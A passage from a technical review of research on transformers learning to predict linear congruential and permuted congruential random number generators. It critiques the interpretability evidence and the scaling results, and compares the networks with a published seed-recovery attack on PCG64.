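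The comparison could not have identified 2048 itself, because it left out the embeddings of 2048 and above. Numbers close to 2033 also scored almost as high, so the head is better described as giving an approximate size than as identifying 2033 exactly.

The largest number seen so far is a crude estimate of the modulus m, but it improves as the sequence gets longer. If the numbers behaved like random draws without repetition, the largest of n numbers would fall short of m by (m + 1)/(n + 1) on average. For m = 2048, the shortfall would be about 120 after 16 numbers, 32 after 64 and 8 after 256. The gcd method usually finds the exact modulus after six or seven numbers, but an attention head can find a maximum much more easily than it can compute a gcd.

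### Replacing the estimate

To test whether later layers use this head's output, Tao and colleagues used *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. They generated a second sequence with the same multiplier, increment and seed but m = 1024. They recorded the head's output on this sequence, then inserted that output while the network processed the original sequence. The network then often predicted numbers below 1024. Patching other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never produced a similar shift.

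Because 1024 divides 2048, each number in the second sequence is the original number without its highest bit. For example, 1086 becomes 62 and 1365 becomes 341, while 712 stays the same. The comparison is well controlled because numbers at the same position can differ in size but always share their ten lower bits.

However, half the numbers below 2048 are also below 1024, so an unpatched network would often predict such numbers too. Tao and colleagues call the shift frequent but don't give a percentage to compare with this baseline of one half. A stricter measure would include only the positions where the correct number is at least 1024. At x(187), for instance, the correct number is 1078. If the patch made the network use 1024 as the modulus and changed nothing else, the prediction should drop to 54.

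*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which Tao and colleagues cite for their method, found that different patching metrics and methods can lead to different interpretations. It also gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input make a network behave abnormally. The replacement here comes from a real LCG sequence, which reduces this risk. But the network still receives a contradictory combination of signals that no training sequence has, because the context contains numbers above 1024 while the patched head indicates that the largest is below 1024.

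### From 2033 to 2048

Even a small error in the modulus can make a prediction wrong. Suppose a predictor has found that a = 5 and c = 31, but uses 2033 as the modulus instead of 2048. At x(186) = 619, it computes 5·619 + 31 = 3126 and subtracts 2033, which gives 1093. The correct answer is 3126 − 2048 = 1078. The error grows by 15 each time the predictor subtracts the modulus, so it reaches 60 after four subtractions.

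Tao and colleagues argue that the low digits can compensate for such an error. If the network used 2033 as the modulus, it would need digits based on 19 and 107, the prime factors of 2033. According to them, these digits reveal regularities in the k-th bit only at jumps that are common multiples of 19 and 2^k. For the fifth bit, the shortest such jump is 608 steps, far longer than the context. But the five lowest bits repeat after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, respectively, whatever the estimate. This regularity could lead the network to use binary digits even though its estimate of the modulus is wrong.

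They then explain how the network might improve the estimate. At m = 2048, the accuracy of individual bits changes sharply after the fifth-lowest, which suggests that the network copies the lowest five. If those five bits follow the regular pattern, the modulus should be a multiple of 2^5 = 32. Dividing the estimate by 32 gives 2033/32 ≈ 63.53, which rounds to 64, and 64·32 = 2048 is the correct modulus.

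The calculation only just works. The table shows the results of applying it to the largest number at earlier points in the same sequence, and what happens if the predictor always rounds up.

| Positions | Largest number so far | Divided by 32 | Nearest multiple of 32 | Next multiple of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–51 | 2002 | 62.56 | 2016 | 2016 |
| 52–176 | 2030 | 63.44 | 2016 | 2048 |
| 177 onwards | 2033 | 63.53 | 2048 | 2048 |

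Rounding to the nearest multiple gives the wrong modulus until position 177. Rounding up gives the right one from position 52, and is also more logical because the modulus must be larger than every number in the sequence. A predictor that used a sixth repeating bit from position 64 could still round to the nearest multiple, since 2030/64 ≈ 31.72 rounds to 32 and 32·64 = 2048.

The general condition in the appendix of Tao and colleagues contains a related mistake. It requires the estimate and the true modulus to give the same quotient when divided by 2^k and rounded down. In their own example, 2033/32 rounds down to 63 while 2048/32 is exactly 64, so the condition fails. Whenever 2^k divides the modulus, the condition fails for every estimate below the modulus, because the true quotient is a whole number and any smaller quotient rounds down to a smaller one. Rounding both quotients up fixes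 the problem, because they then agree exactly when the estimate falls short by less than 2^k, which is the second condition in the appendix.

Tao and colleagues call this argument hypothetical and leave the proof to future work. They do not show that any part of the network divides or rounds. The argument can be tested, though, because some sequences approach the modulus sooner than others. If LCG numbers behaved like random draws, rounding the largest of 128 numbers up to a multiple of 32 would give 2048 in about 87% of sequences, and rounding it to the nearest multiple would do so in about 61%. If the network depends on such rounding, it should predict the high bits less accurately when the largest number so far is too small to round to 2048. Sorting the existing test sequences by their largest number would be enough to check this.

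### A head that changes how far it looks back

The network also has to use the right jump distances. In the second layer, Tao and colleagues found a head whose attention pattern changes with the modulus. For each position, they took the four earlier numbers with the largest attention weights and measured the spacing between them. The spacings were consistently multiples of 4 in a sequence with m = 2048, a = 5 and c = 31, and multiples of 14 in a sequence with m = 2352, a = 85 and c = 5.

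For each modulus, some of the lowest digits repeat at the distance the head looks back. When the modulus is 2048, numbers four places apart have the same lowest two bits. When it is 2352, numbers 14 places apart have the same parity and the same lowest base-7 digit. Tao and colleagues conclude that the head adjusts its lookback to the modulus so that the network can copy low digits, and that later layers compute the higher ones. The head is in the second layer, which fits the idea that the network must gather information about the modulus before it can choose a distance.

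The spacing between the four numbers alone doesn't show that the head can copy from them. The numbers 5, 9, 13 and 17 places before the next number are also four apart, but their lowest two bits match those of the latest number rather than the next one.

It is also unclear whether the head relies on the estimated modulus. In a full-period sequence with m = 2352, numbers with the same remainder mod 14 appear every 14 places. The first layer supplies remainders mod 14, so a head that matched them would attend at multiples of 14 without any estimate of m. But matching remainders for one fixed divisor cannot explain both results. Matching mod 28, for example, would produce attention at multiples of 4 when m = 2048 and at multiples of 28 when m = 2352. The head probably changes which remainders it uses, but the cause could be the digits that repeat in the context rather than the estimate from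 the largest number.

### Which steps have the best support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish between observing a component and intervening on it. Probes and attention plots can establish associations. Pruning and patching can show that changing a component changes the network's behaviour on the tested inputs, but not that it is the only component responsible. By this standard, the parts of the proposed algorithm rank as follows, from strongest to weakest:

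1. **Heads specialised by prime factor.** Disabling different heads damaged different digits, and the damage changed with the modulus in the expected way.
2. **The head that estimates the modulus.** Patching shifted the predictions in the expected direction, but the test used one replacement modulus and had no numerical baseline.
3. **The adaptive lookback head.** The evidence consists of attention patterns in one sequence for each of two moduli, without an intervention.
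4. **The open arc as preparation for modular arithmetic.** The arc shows that the embeddings encode order, which many other tasks would also produce.
5. **Rounding to the correct modulus.** The arithmetic is possible, but no experiment shows that the network performs it.

This evidence does not fully support Tao and colleagues' claim that the patching test confirms one head's unique contribution to the estimate, because they patched heads individually and could have missed heads that contribute only in combination. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats patching one component at a time as exploratory, and recommends confirming a proposed circuit by patching many components together and checking whether the network still performs as expected.

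No experiment has yet linked the estimated modulus to the choice of digits. Replacing an estimate of 2048 with one of 1024 cannot test this link, because both are powers of two and need the same kind of digits. A better test would take the estimate from a sequence with m = 2352 and insert it while the network processes a sequence with m = 2048. If the spacings in the second-layer head changed from multiples of 4 to multiples of 14, the estimate would be controlling the lookback. If they stayed at multiples of 4, the network would more likely be choosing its digits from the repetitions in the context.

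## Raising the modulus: context, number format and reliability

The networks in the last two sections worked with moduli below 8000, small enough for every possible number to have its own token. This is impractical at m = 2^32. The token list would have about 4.3 billion entries, and with embeddings of 1024 numbers each, the embedding table alone would hold 4.4 trillion adjustable numbers. The training set that Tao and colleagues used for this modulus has only 2^29 numbers in all, so at least seven out of eight tokens would never appear in it.

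### Splitting each number into digits

Tao and colleagues therefore wrote each number as several digits in a base b and gave every digit a token, with the lowest digit first. This is *base-b tokenization*. With b = 256 each digit is one byte, and the list has 256 tokens whatever the modulus. Their example is 3,214,748,365, which they divide by 256 again and again, keeping the remainders:

- 3,214,748,365 = 256·12,557,610 + 205
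- 12,557,610 = 256·49,053 + 42
- 49,053 = 256·191 + 157
- 191 = 256·0 + 191

The network receives the four tokens 205, 42, 157, 191.

Putting the lowest digit first suits LCGs because the low digits never depend on the high ones. At m = 2^32, the network can predict the easy low byte first, and when it reaches the last and hardest byte, the other three are already in its context.

The token 42 could be any of the four bytes of any number, so the network also needs each token's position. Tao and colleagues supply it by adding two learned vectors to each token's embedding, using a variant of the *abacus embedding*. Every digit of a number gets the same vector for the number's place in the sequence, plus a vector, reused across numbers, for the digit's place within its number. If the example were the tenth number in a sequence, its token 42 would get the vectors for "tenth number" and "second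 digit". Looking back 32 numbers to the same digit then changes only the first vector, however many digits each number has.

Splitting each number into digits makes the context longer. A sequence of 512 numbers takes up 1023 tokens at m = 2^16 and 2047 at m = 2^32 (the last token is predicted but never used as input, so it isn't counted). Smaller bases lengthen the context further. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that feeding in an 8-bit number as single bits would make the context eight times as long and attention roughly 64 times as computationally demanding, because attention compares each position with all earlier ones.

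They call base 256 a practical trade-off, and it is not always the best choice. For generators with nine-bit outputs, they switched to base 64 because training with base 256 gave consistently worse results. They don't say why, but one possibility is that base 256 splits the nine bits more unevenly, into tokens of eight bits and one, while base 64 splits them into six and three.

### How the context grows when the modulus is fixed

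For each power-of-two modulus from 2^16 to 2^32, Tao and colleagues trained a two-layer network on about a million full-period sequences of 512 numbers. Training ran for 200,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or about 98 passes through the data. They tested the networks on 512 new multipliers and 64 new increments.

At m = 2^32, the top of this range, copying is almost useless. Even for the last number in a sequence, only the lowest eight of the 32 bits have completed a cycle, so a predictor that copied those and guessed the other 24 would be right about once in 17 million attempts. At least one network nevertheless reached 100% accuracy at this modulus. This is much stronger evidence that a network can compute high bits than any result at m = 2048, where guessing the uncopied bits sometimes works.

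Tao and colleagues then measured how many numbers a network needs to see before its accuracy reaches 100%, and plotted this against the modulus with both axes logarithmic. On such a *log-log plot*, a relation of the form

N = C·m^γ

becomes a straight line, because log N = log C + γ·log m. The slope of the line is the exponent γ. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the modulus doubles the context needed, and a slope of 0 would mean that the context doesn't depend on the modulus at all.

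They report a slope of about 1/4, so the network needs about twice as much context each time the modulus becomes 16 times larger. From 2^16 to 2^32, the modulus grows by a factor of 65,536 and the required context by a factor of about 16. The sequences at 2^32 were 512 numbers long, so the successful network needed fewer than 512 numbers of context, and an exact m^(1/4) law would put the requirement at 2^16 below 32.

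This growth is slow compared with copying, but algebra needs no extra context as the modulus rises. If the modulus is known, three numbers determine the next one, whether the modulus is 16 or 2^32. The difference rules fall between copying and algebra, and the formula from the section on prediction methods gives the context that each rule would need. The figures below are calculated for the least favourable full-period multipliers.

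| Method | Numbers needed at 2^16 | Numbers needed at 2^32 | Approximate growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying low digits | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 | m |
| Second differences | 256 | 65,536 | m^(1/2) |
| Third differences | 48 | 3072 | m^(1/3) |
| Fourth differences | 32 | 512 | m^(1/4) |
| Fifth differences | 20 | 160 | m^(1/5) |
| Differences at spacing 1 | 9 | 17 | log m |
| Exact algebra, m known | 3 | 3 | none |

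The pattern in the last column arises because a rule of order d guarantees d more bits each time the spacing doubles. With fourth differences, adding four bits to the modulus therefore requires doubling the context once, which is a slope of exactly 1/4.

The match with the measured slope is suggestive, particularly since a fourth-difference rule was already a candidate for the high bits at m = 2048. But the successful network at 2^32 cannot have used the rule in the table, which needs 512 earlier numbers, because the last number in the sequence has only 511 before it. Related rules remain possible, since a version with unequal spacings (128, 128, 64 and 64) would work from position 384, and fifth differences from position 160. A network could also produce a slope near 1/4 in some other way, such as by using higher orders imperfectly as the modulus grows. Tao and colleagues do not explain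 the exponent.

### Only one run in five succeeded at 2^32

The exponent of 1/4 comes from the best network at each modulus. Tao and colleagues trained five networks per modulus, and their main plot shows the smallest context that any of the five needed. The runs differed either in the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, or in the random choice of training sequences.

At m = 2^20, all the networks reached 100% accuracy and stayed there, though some needed more context than others. At m = 2^32, only one of the five networks reached and held 100%. If success means holding 100%, the median network at 2^32 never succeeds within the sequence, so the quarter-power law cannot describe a typical run over the whole range. The abstract's claim that transformers learn LCGs "up to m = 2^32" is correct, but at that size it is based on a single network.

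Five runs are also too few to estimate the success rate well. With one success in five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The failures don't show that 2^32 is close to a limit either, because every modulus got the same number of training steps and the networks that failed might have needed more. In their later work on scrambled LCGs, Tao and Barkeshli overcame similar failures by starting from weights trained on a smaller modulus, but there is no report of this method being used for plain LCGs at 2^32.

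Repeating the experiment takes considerable computing time. Tao and colleagues needed almost 22 hours on four Nvidia A100 processors to train one network at 2^32. A network of the same size took under five hours at 2^16, and they attribute the difference to the longer context at 2^32. If one run in five succeeds, each network that solves 2^32 would take about 109 hours on the same four processors. The algebraic method needs one modular division and a multiplication.

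### Multipliers with good spectral quality

Some full-period multipliers are better than others. The traditional way to compare them is the *spectral test*, which treats successive numbers as coordinates. Pairs (x(t), x(t+1)) from an LCG always fall on evenly spaced parallel lines, and triples fall on parallel planes. The test measures the gaps between these lines or planes. With a = 1, all the pairs lie on two lines, while a good multiplier spreads them over many lines that are close together.

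At m = 2^32, Tao and colleagues compared arbitrary full-period multipliers with spectrally good ones from Steele and Vigna's *Computationally easy, spectrally good multipliers for congruential pseudorandom number generators* (2020). The network reached 100% accuracy after the same amount of context for both groups, but until then it was consistently less accurate on the spectrally good multipliers. This differs from the one-layer network at m = 2048, whose accuracy curves for several multipliers coincided exactly.

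Sequences from Steele and Vigna's multipliers may be harder for a network to predict because they look more random in space, but the number of factors of two in a − 1 could also explain the difficulty. Difference rules work sooner when a − 1 contains more factors of two, and for half of all full-period multipliers it contains only two, the minimum. Two of the large multipliers that Steele and Vigna list leave remainder 5 after division by 8, so a − 1 has only two factors of two. If their multipliers for 2^32 have the same form, they all belong to the harder half.

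A predictor using fifth differences would then behave much as the network did. At position 80, it could determine all 32 bits for any multiplier with at least three factors of two in a − 1, but only 28 bits for the rest. It would be right about 53% of the time on arbitrary multipliers and 6% of the time on the harder half. Its accuracy would therefore be lower on the spectrally good group at first, but from position 160 it would be right every time on both groups.

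This means the comparison mixes a multiplier's spectral quality with its remainder after division by 8, though it doesn't establish that the network uses fifth differences. Comparing the spectrally good multipliers only with arbitrary ones that also leave remainder 5 would separate the two properties. If the gap disappeared, spectral quality would not be the cause.

### New moduli up to 2^16

To predict sequences with unseen moduli, Tao and colleagues used a deeper network, with six layers and about 76 million parameters. They trained it on 32,768 moduli, roughly half of those between 1024 and 65,536. Training ran for 2 million steps of 128 sequences each and took 85 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They tested the network on moduli that were powers of 2, 3, 5 and 7 because, they say, designers usually choose prime powers as moduli for LCGs.

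The context the network needed to reach 60% accuracy grew roughly as m^γ, where m is the modulus and γ is between 0.24 and 0.33. Raising the modulus from 2^11 to 2^16 therefore multiplies the necessary context by 2.3 to 3.1.

These exponents are less certain than the one for a fixed modulus because the range from 1024 to 65,536 includes few suitable moduli. There are six powers of two from 2048 to 65,536 and four powers of three (2187, 6561, 19,683 and 59,049). A slope fitted to so few points can change noticeably if one point shifts.

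An unknown modulus may add considerable difficulty even though its exponent is similar to the fixed-modulus exponent of 1/4. One experiment used a threshold of perfect accuracy and the other used 60%, and the choice of threshold can change the exponent. For scrambled LCGs, Tao and Barkeshli found an exponent of about 1/2 with a threshold of 90%, but only about 1/3 when the threshold was a fixed multiple of the accuracy of random guessing. Using 60% for both tasks would allow a fair comparison.

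Even a 60% threshold is demanding when the modulus is a power of two. A predictor that got every bit right except one, and guessed that one, would score 50%. To pass 60%, the network has to do better than chance on every bit, including the highest. A network that scores 60% is still wrong in two predictions out of five, whereas the gcd method is usually exact after six or seven numbers at any of these sizes.

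### How much the base gives away

To test whether the number format matters, Tao and colleagues trained a second network for unseen moduli, with numbers written in base 243 = 3^5 instead of base 256 = 2^8. The training moduli went up to 59,049 = 3^10, the largest that two base-243 digits can cover. The set-up was otherwise the same.

| Base | Moduli predicted best | Moduli predicted less well |
|---|---|---|
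| 256 = 2^8 | powers of 2, such as 2048 and 16,384 | powers of 3, 5 and 7 |
| 243 = 3^5 | powers of 3, such as 2187 and 19,683 | powers of 2, 5 and 7 |

(Their caption gives one of the powers of three as 2178, evidently a slip for 2187 = 3^7.)

Only one network seems to have been trained for each base, which would normally be a serious weakness given how much the runs at 2^32 varied. But a lucky run should improve results on all moduli, while each base improved results on its own prime, a reversal that chance is unlikely to produce.

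Tao and colleagues' explanation is probably correct. If the base divides the modulus, the lowest token follows its own LCG and repeats early. For m = 2048 in base 256, the first token holds the number's lowest eight bits and has a period of 256, while the second holds the other three bits. The format therefore already separates the digits that repeat sooner from those that repeat later.

With the wrong base, this separation disappears, although the tokens still contain the information. In base 243, the number 5000 becomes the tokens 140 and 20, because 5000 = 20·243 + 140. Neither token alone determines whether the number is even. Since 243 is odd, the network would have to add the two tokens and check whether the sum, 160, is even. To find the lowest two bits, it would have to add the first token to three times the second and take the remainder mod 4. Base 256 has the same problem with powers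 of three. In that base, 5000 becomes 136 and 19, and the network would have to add them to get 155, which has the same remainder mod 3 as 5000, namely 2.

So a matching base provides part of the structure that the networks for small moduli had to learn in their embedding tables. The 256 tokens are still only labels, so the network must learn the eight bits inside each one to use cycles shorter than 256 steps. This matters a great deal at 2^32, where the sequences have 512 numbers and the lowest token's 256-step cycle repeats only once. The network also has to learn how the low bytes affect the high ones.

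For the fixed-modulus experiments, Tao and colleagues deliberately chose a helpful number format, base 256. They recommend a base that divides the modulus, and 256 divides every power of two from 2^16 to 2^32. They report no runs at these sizes with a base that doesn't divide the modulus, so we don't know how much of the success at 2^32, or of the m^(1/4) growth, depends on the format. Training with an odd base, such as 243 or 257, would test this directly. If the networks still reached 100% when given more context, they would have found the binary structure without help from the format. For now, the evidence that a network can find the digits on its own comes from the smaller moduli, where each number was a single label.

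## Predicting generators that hide part of their state

In the experiments on plain LCGs, each number in a sequence was the generator's complete state, the value from which the rule computes the next one. Many practical generators hide part of their state. A *truncated LCG* outputs only the top bits, and a *permuted congruential generator* (PCG) scrambles the bits before truncating them. O'Neill, in *PCG*, describes the idea as passing a fast generator of "medium quality" through an efficient permutation function. In both types, the hidden state s(t) still follows the usual LCG rule, and x(t) denotes the output.

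### From a 16-bit state to an 8-bit output

Suppose m = 2^16 and the current state is 46,396, which is 10110101 00111100 in binary. A truncated LCG that keeps eight bits outputs the first half, 10110101, or 181. If it keeps only one bit, it outputs 1.

Truncation removes the lowest bits, which have the shortest periods. The eight visible bits are the ninth to the sixteenth, with periods from 512 to 65,536. Higher bits still have longer periods, and the lowest visible bit repeats 128 times as often as the highest.

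The PCG variant that Tao and Barkeshli study most closely is XSLRR-16/8, which has a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output. It turns the same state into an output in three steps:

1. Read the top three bits, called *control bits*, as a number v. Here they are 101, so v = 5.
2. Combine the two halves of the state with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Here 10110101 and 00111100 give 10001001, or 137.
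3. Rotate the result v places to the right, so that bits pushed off the right end come back in on the left. Here 10001001 becomes 01001100, and the output is 76.

The XOR combines each bit of the lower half with the bit eight places above it. The upper bit has the longer period, so the combined bit has that period too. The periods therefore run from 512 to 65,536, as in the truncated LCG. The rotation then moves each bit to a position set by the control bits, so the periods no longer increase with bit position. Every output position holds bits of all eight periods at different times and repeats only after the full 65,536 steps. With such scrambling, a 49-bit state is enough to pass BigCrush, whereas a plain LCG needs 88 bits.

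Some structure remains in the output. After 32,768 steps, for instance, only the top bit of the state has changed. A state of 46,396 becomes 13,628, and the output changes from 01001100 to 10000100, which is the first pattern with its halves swapped and one bit flipped.

Tao and Barkeshli also test two variants that output higher bits of the state. XSHRR shifts the state by a smaller amount before the XOR, keeps the eight bits just below the control bits and rotates them. XSHRS doesn't rotate anything. Its control bits decide how far down the eight-bit output window slides. (The printed formula for XSHRS shifts the state by 8 + v places, which would leave only five bits when v = 3. The description in words and the diagram both start the window just below the control bits.)

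### Predicting from a single visible bit

To measure the effect of truncation alone, Tao and Barkeshli trained a separate network for each number of visible bits from 1 to 16, with m = 2^16. They tested the networks on full-period sequences with new multipliers and increments. When only the top bit was visible, the network predicted the 256th output correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each one-bit output is compatible with 32,768 states, so the network has to combine evidence from many outputs.

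The 16,384 valid multipliers, 32,768 valid increments and 65,536 seeds amount to 14 + 15 + 16 = 45 unknown bits, so 64 one-bit outputs provide enough evidence in principle. However, the networks with few visible bits were much less accurate at the 64th output. They need a longer context because of how they use the outputs, not because the outputs contain too little information.

It is also easier to reach 95% accuracy on one bit than on a whole byte. A predictor that got each of eight bits right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole byte right only about 66% of the time.

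### One variant or several

Tao and Barkeshli then compared networks trained on a single generator type with one trained on all of them. The mixed training set had six configurations: truncated LCGs, XSLRR and XSHRR with two or three control bits each, and XSHRS with two. All had 16-bit states and 8-bit outputs. The single-type networks were near perfect after 128 outputs, while the network trained on the mixture passed 90% accuracy on every type after 512.

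Of the generator types in the mixture, the network learned truncated LCGs fastest. It took longer to learn types with more control bits and ended with lower accuracy on them, which is consistent with the rotation hiding the order of the bits. Accuracy rose in steps at powers of two, as it did for plain LCGs.

Tao and Barkeshli attribute the mixture's extra difficulty to the need to infer which permutation produced the sequence. The training schedule may also have contributed. The mixed network trained for twice as many steps as a single-type network, but on six times as many sequences, so it trained on each configuration about a third as often. Training the mixed network three times as long would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

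Scrambling alone does not require a deep network. A one-layer network reached 98.6% accuracy at the 512th output of XSLRR-14/7, which has a 14-bit state. On XSLRR-16/8, one layer reached only 44.2% at the same position.

### Context grows with the square root of the modulus

Tao and Barkeshli measured how much context a four-layer network needs to exceed 90% accuracy on XSLRR. For moduli from 2^14 to 2^22, the answer was about

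N = ½·√m,

or 128 outputs at 2^16 and 1024 at 2^22. Each time the modulus becomes four times as large, the network needs twice as much context. For plain LCGs, the requirement grew only as m^(1/4).

They don't explain the formula, but one possible reason is the way the hidden state changes. With a state of 2n bits, half the square root of m is 2^(n−1). A jump of that many steps leaves the lower half of the state unchanged except for its top bit, which always flips. If a predictor undoes the rotations of two outputs this far apart and combines them with XOR, the lower halves cancel apart from that one known bit, and what remains depends only on the upper halves. For XSLRR-16/8, this first becomes possible at a distance of 128. Nobody has tested whether a network does anything like this.

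The exponent of 1/2 is also less precise than it looks. XSLRR requires an even number of state bits, so this range contains only five possible moduli. Since accuracy jumps at powers of two, the measured context lengths also tend to be powers of two. If the required context length followed a smooth curve, rounded up to the next power of two, any exponent between about 3/8 and 5/8 could produce the same four doublings.

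The exponent also depends on the accuracy threshold. An output has √m possible values, so a random guess is right with probability 1/√m. The exponent was between 0.4 and 0.5 when Tao and Barkeshli required accuracy a fixed amount above chance, but about 1/3 when they required a fixed multiple of chance. The second threshold gets easier to meet as the modulus grows. For example, ten times chance is 7.8% at m = 2^14 but 0.5% at m = 2^22.

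NumPy's PCG64 is the 128-bit version of XSLRR. If the formula held up to its modulus, a network would need

½·√(2^128) = 2^63 ≈ 9.2·10^18

outputs. At eight bytes each, these would fill about 74 exabytes, and a computer that produced a billion per second would take 292 years to generate them. Attention also compares every pair of positions, so by Tao and Barkeshli's cost formula a single pass of a network no larger than theirs would take about 2^139 operations.

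These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the experiments cover a 256-fold range of moduli and the calculation extends it by a factor of 2^106. Using an exponent of 0.4 from 2^22 upwards would reduce the requirement to about 6·10^15 outputs, which is still infeasible. The exponent of 1/3 would give a much smaller number, but the accuracy would be worthless, because a thousand times chance for 64-bit outputs is one correct prediction in 18 quadrillion.

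### Starting from a smaller modulus

At larger moduli, training can fail even when the context is long enough. The network trained from random weights at m = 2^20 stalled at 4% accuracy, even though its context of 640 outputs exceeded the 512 that the formula requires. Tao and Barkeshli tried two remedies. *Pretrained initialization* starts from the weights of a network that has already learned a smaller modulus. *Curriculum training* mixes in sequences from a smaller modulus and gradually removes them.

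Starting from pretrained weights helped most, letting the network skip the long plateau and reach higher accuracy. Curriculum training alone only partly solved the problem, but adding it to pretrained initialization improved the results further. In the combined version, 1% of the sequences (about five in each batch of 512) initially came from m = 2^18. This share fell to zero over the first 50,000 steps, and the last 25,000 steps used only the target modulus.

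| Modulus | ½·√m | Context | Starting weights | Steps | Accuracy at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^18 | 256 | 512 | random | 50,000 | 99.1% |
| 2^20 | 512 | 640 | from 2^18 | 75,000 | 97.0% |
| 2^22 | 1024 | 1279 | from 2^20 | 100,000 | 92.6% |

All three runs used a curriculum. The falling accuracy partly reflects the context lengths at which Tao and Barkeshli measured it. The context was twice the expected requirement at 2^18, but only a quarter longer than required at the two larger moduli.

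In experiments with modulus 2^18, mixing in a surprisingly small share of easier sequences, with modulus 2^16, greatly improved accuracy on the larger modulus even when the network didn't learn to predict the smaller one. This curriculum also made training work over a wider range of learning rates, so it may help partly by making optimization more stable.

In their abstract, Tao and Barkeshli call curriculum learning a critical necessity at these sizes. Their evidence supports this for a fixed training budget. At 2^18, they compared a three-layer network trained from scratch for 400,000 steps with one that started from pretrained weights and trained for 100,000. In both, the embeddings settled before the deeper layers, but with pretrained weights the embeddings were usable almost immediately. Pretraining therefore seems to shorten the delay before the embeddings become usable. It is unknown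 whether a network could learn 2^20 from scratch with several times as many steps.

### Embeddings that ignore rotation

The embeddings transfer well because they group the outputs similarly at every modulus. Tao and Barkeshli applied principal component analysis to the embedding table of a network trained on XSLRR-16/8. The first component follows the number of zeros in an output's binary form. The second follows the number of runs of zeros, counting a run that wraps around from the right end to the left as one.

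Rotating the bits changes neither the number of zeros nor the number of runs they form, if the last bit is counted as next to the first. In the example above, the rotation turned 10001001 (137) into 01001100 (76). Both bytes have five zeros in two runs, so they fall into the same cluster. The 256 possible bytes form 36 groups whose members are rotations of one another, but only 18 clusters, because some bytes match in both properties without being rotations of each other. For example, 00001011 and 00010011 both have five zeros in two runs, but neither is a rotation of the other.

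This arrangement suits the generator because the rotation amount depends on hidden bits, and a network that has not yet inferred the amount can still use the properties that rotation leaves unchanged. The arrangement also changes fairly little when the modulus changes. Going from 8-bit to 9-bit outputs puts a zero in front of each of the first 256 numbers, so each gains exactly one zero and their order along the first component stays the same. The number of runs changes only for the quarter of these numbers whose 8-bit form both begins and ends with 1.

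However, the first two components account for only 9% of the variation in the table, and the first four for about 15%. The third compares the bits in even places with those in odd places, so rotating by one place reverses its sign. The fifth and sixth have no clear interpretation. The network has to predict an exact byte, so some of the remaining components must distinguish the members of each cluster. Tao and Barkeshli did not remove any of the components to see whether accuracy would fall.

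The clusters also depend on the training data. In the network trained on the mixture of generators, the embeddings formed two broad bands, one for even numbers and one for odd, each ordered roughly by the number of ones.

### Attention and the differences between variants

In the mixed network's first layer, attention peaks at distances of 64, 128 and 256. Many of the state's low bits repeat at these distances, even though the output never shows those bits directly. In later layers, attention shifts to nearer outputs. Tao and Barkeshli infer that the network first works out the overall recurrence and then relies on local context. The peaks are consistent with the first step, but they are averages over all positions and heads, and no intervention shows what information the network uses from those distances.

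The middle of the network also learns to distinguish the generator types, although the training data don't label them. Tao and Barkeshli compared the average output of the third layer's MLP block for each type. At the 64th position, truncated LCGs were already separate from the PCGs, and at the 128th all the variants were separate. Variants with the same permutation but different numbers of control bits were still more similar to each other than to the rest. The embeddings and the first layer showed little separation.

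This complicates the explanation of why the mixed network needs more context. If it could tell the variants apart by the 128th output, where single-type networks are already near perfect, then identifying the permutation cannot be its only difficulty. But a clear separation between averages doesn't mean the network has identified the variant of every sequence.

Disabling single heads gave some causal evidence that certain heads in the last layer matter for particular generators. Removing head 0 or head 6 greatly reduced accuracy on truncated LCGs and hardly affected XSLRR, while removing head 3 or head 5 did the reverse. The experiment doesn't show what these heads compute, and Tao and Barkeshli leave a full account of the mechanism to future work. The evidence is more limited than for plain LCGs, where patching and digit-by-digit ablations tied specific components to specific digits.

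### Comparison with the attack on PCG64

Tao and Barkeshli write that their networks succeed at tasks "beyond published classical attacks". They mainly compare their work with that of Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage, who broke the full 128-bit generator in *Practical seed-recovery for the PCG Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (2020). That attack assumes the multiplier is known, which is realistic for PCG64 because its multiplier is a fixed constant.

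If the increment is also known, the attack works roughly as follows:

1. Guess the lowest 20 bits of the first state and the rotation amounts of three consecutive outputs.
2. Use the LCG rule to compute the lowest 20 bits of the next two states, since these bits never depend on higher ones.
3. Undo the guessed rotations. This reveals the XOR of the two halves of each state, so each known low bit gives the bit 64 places above it.
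4. Treat the middle of the state as a truncated LCG with 26 of its 64 bits visible, and recover the rest with a lattice method, which finds the point of a regular grid closest to the known values.
5. Check the result against the actual outputs.

Like the digit methods for plain LCGs, the attack exploits the fact that the low bits form a small generator of their own. Guessing 19 low bits almost always worked, and the search took 23 minutes of processor time.

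A secret increment, the default in NumPy, makes the search much longer. The attacker must also guess the low bits of the increment and more rotations, and works with differences between states to eliminate the rest of the increment. Bouillaguet and colleagues needed 64 outputs, or 512 bytes. Sauvage and Bouillaguet's code, *cbouilla/pcg*, uses ten of them for the long search and all 64 for the quick steps that follow. The expected running time is about 20,000 CPU hours. The paper's abstract gives this as the worst case, but the body gives a worst case ten times as long. When O'Neill sent the researchers outputs from secret seeds, they returned the correct seeds the next day. The secret-increment search took 12,500 CPU hours, or 35 minutes on a large cluster.

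| | Networks on XSLRR | Attack on PCG64 |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 2^14 to 2^22 | 2^128 |
| Multiplier | new in each test | known |
| Increment | new in each test | secret |
| Modulus and permutation | learned from training data | known |
| Outputs needed | 64 to 1024 | 64 |
| Result | over 90% of predictions correct | exact state, so every later output |

Unlike this attack, the networks can handle an unknown multiplier, and they aren't given the generator's formula. But in the single-type experiments, every training sequence uses the same modulus and permutation as the test sequences, so the networks can learn from examples what the attacker knows in advance.

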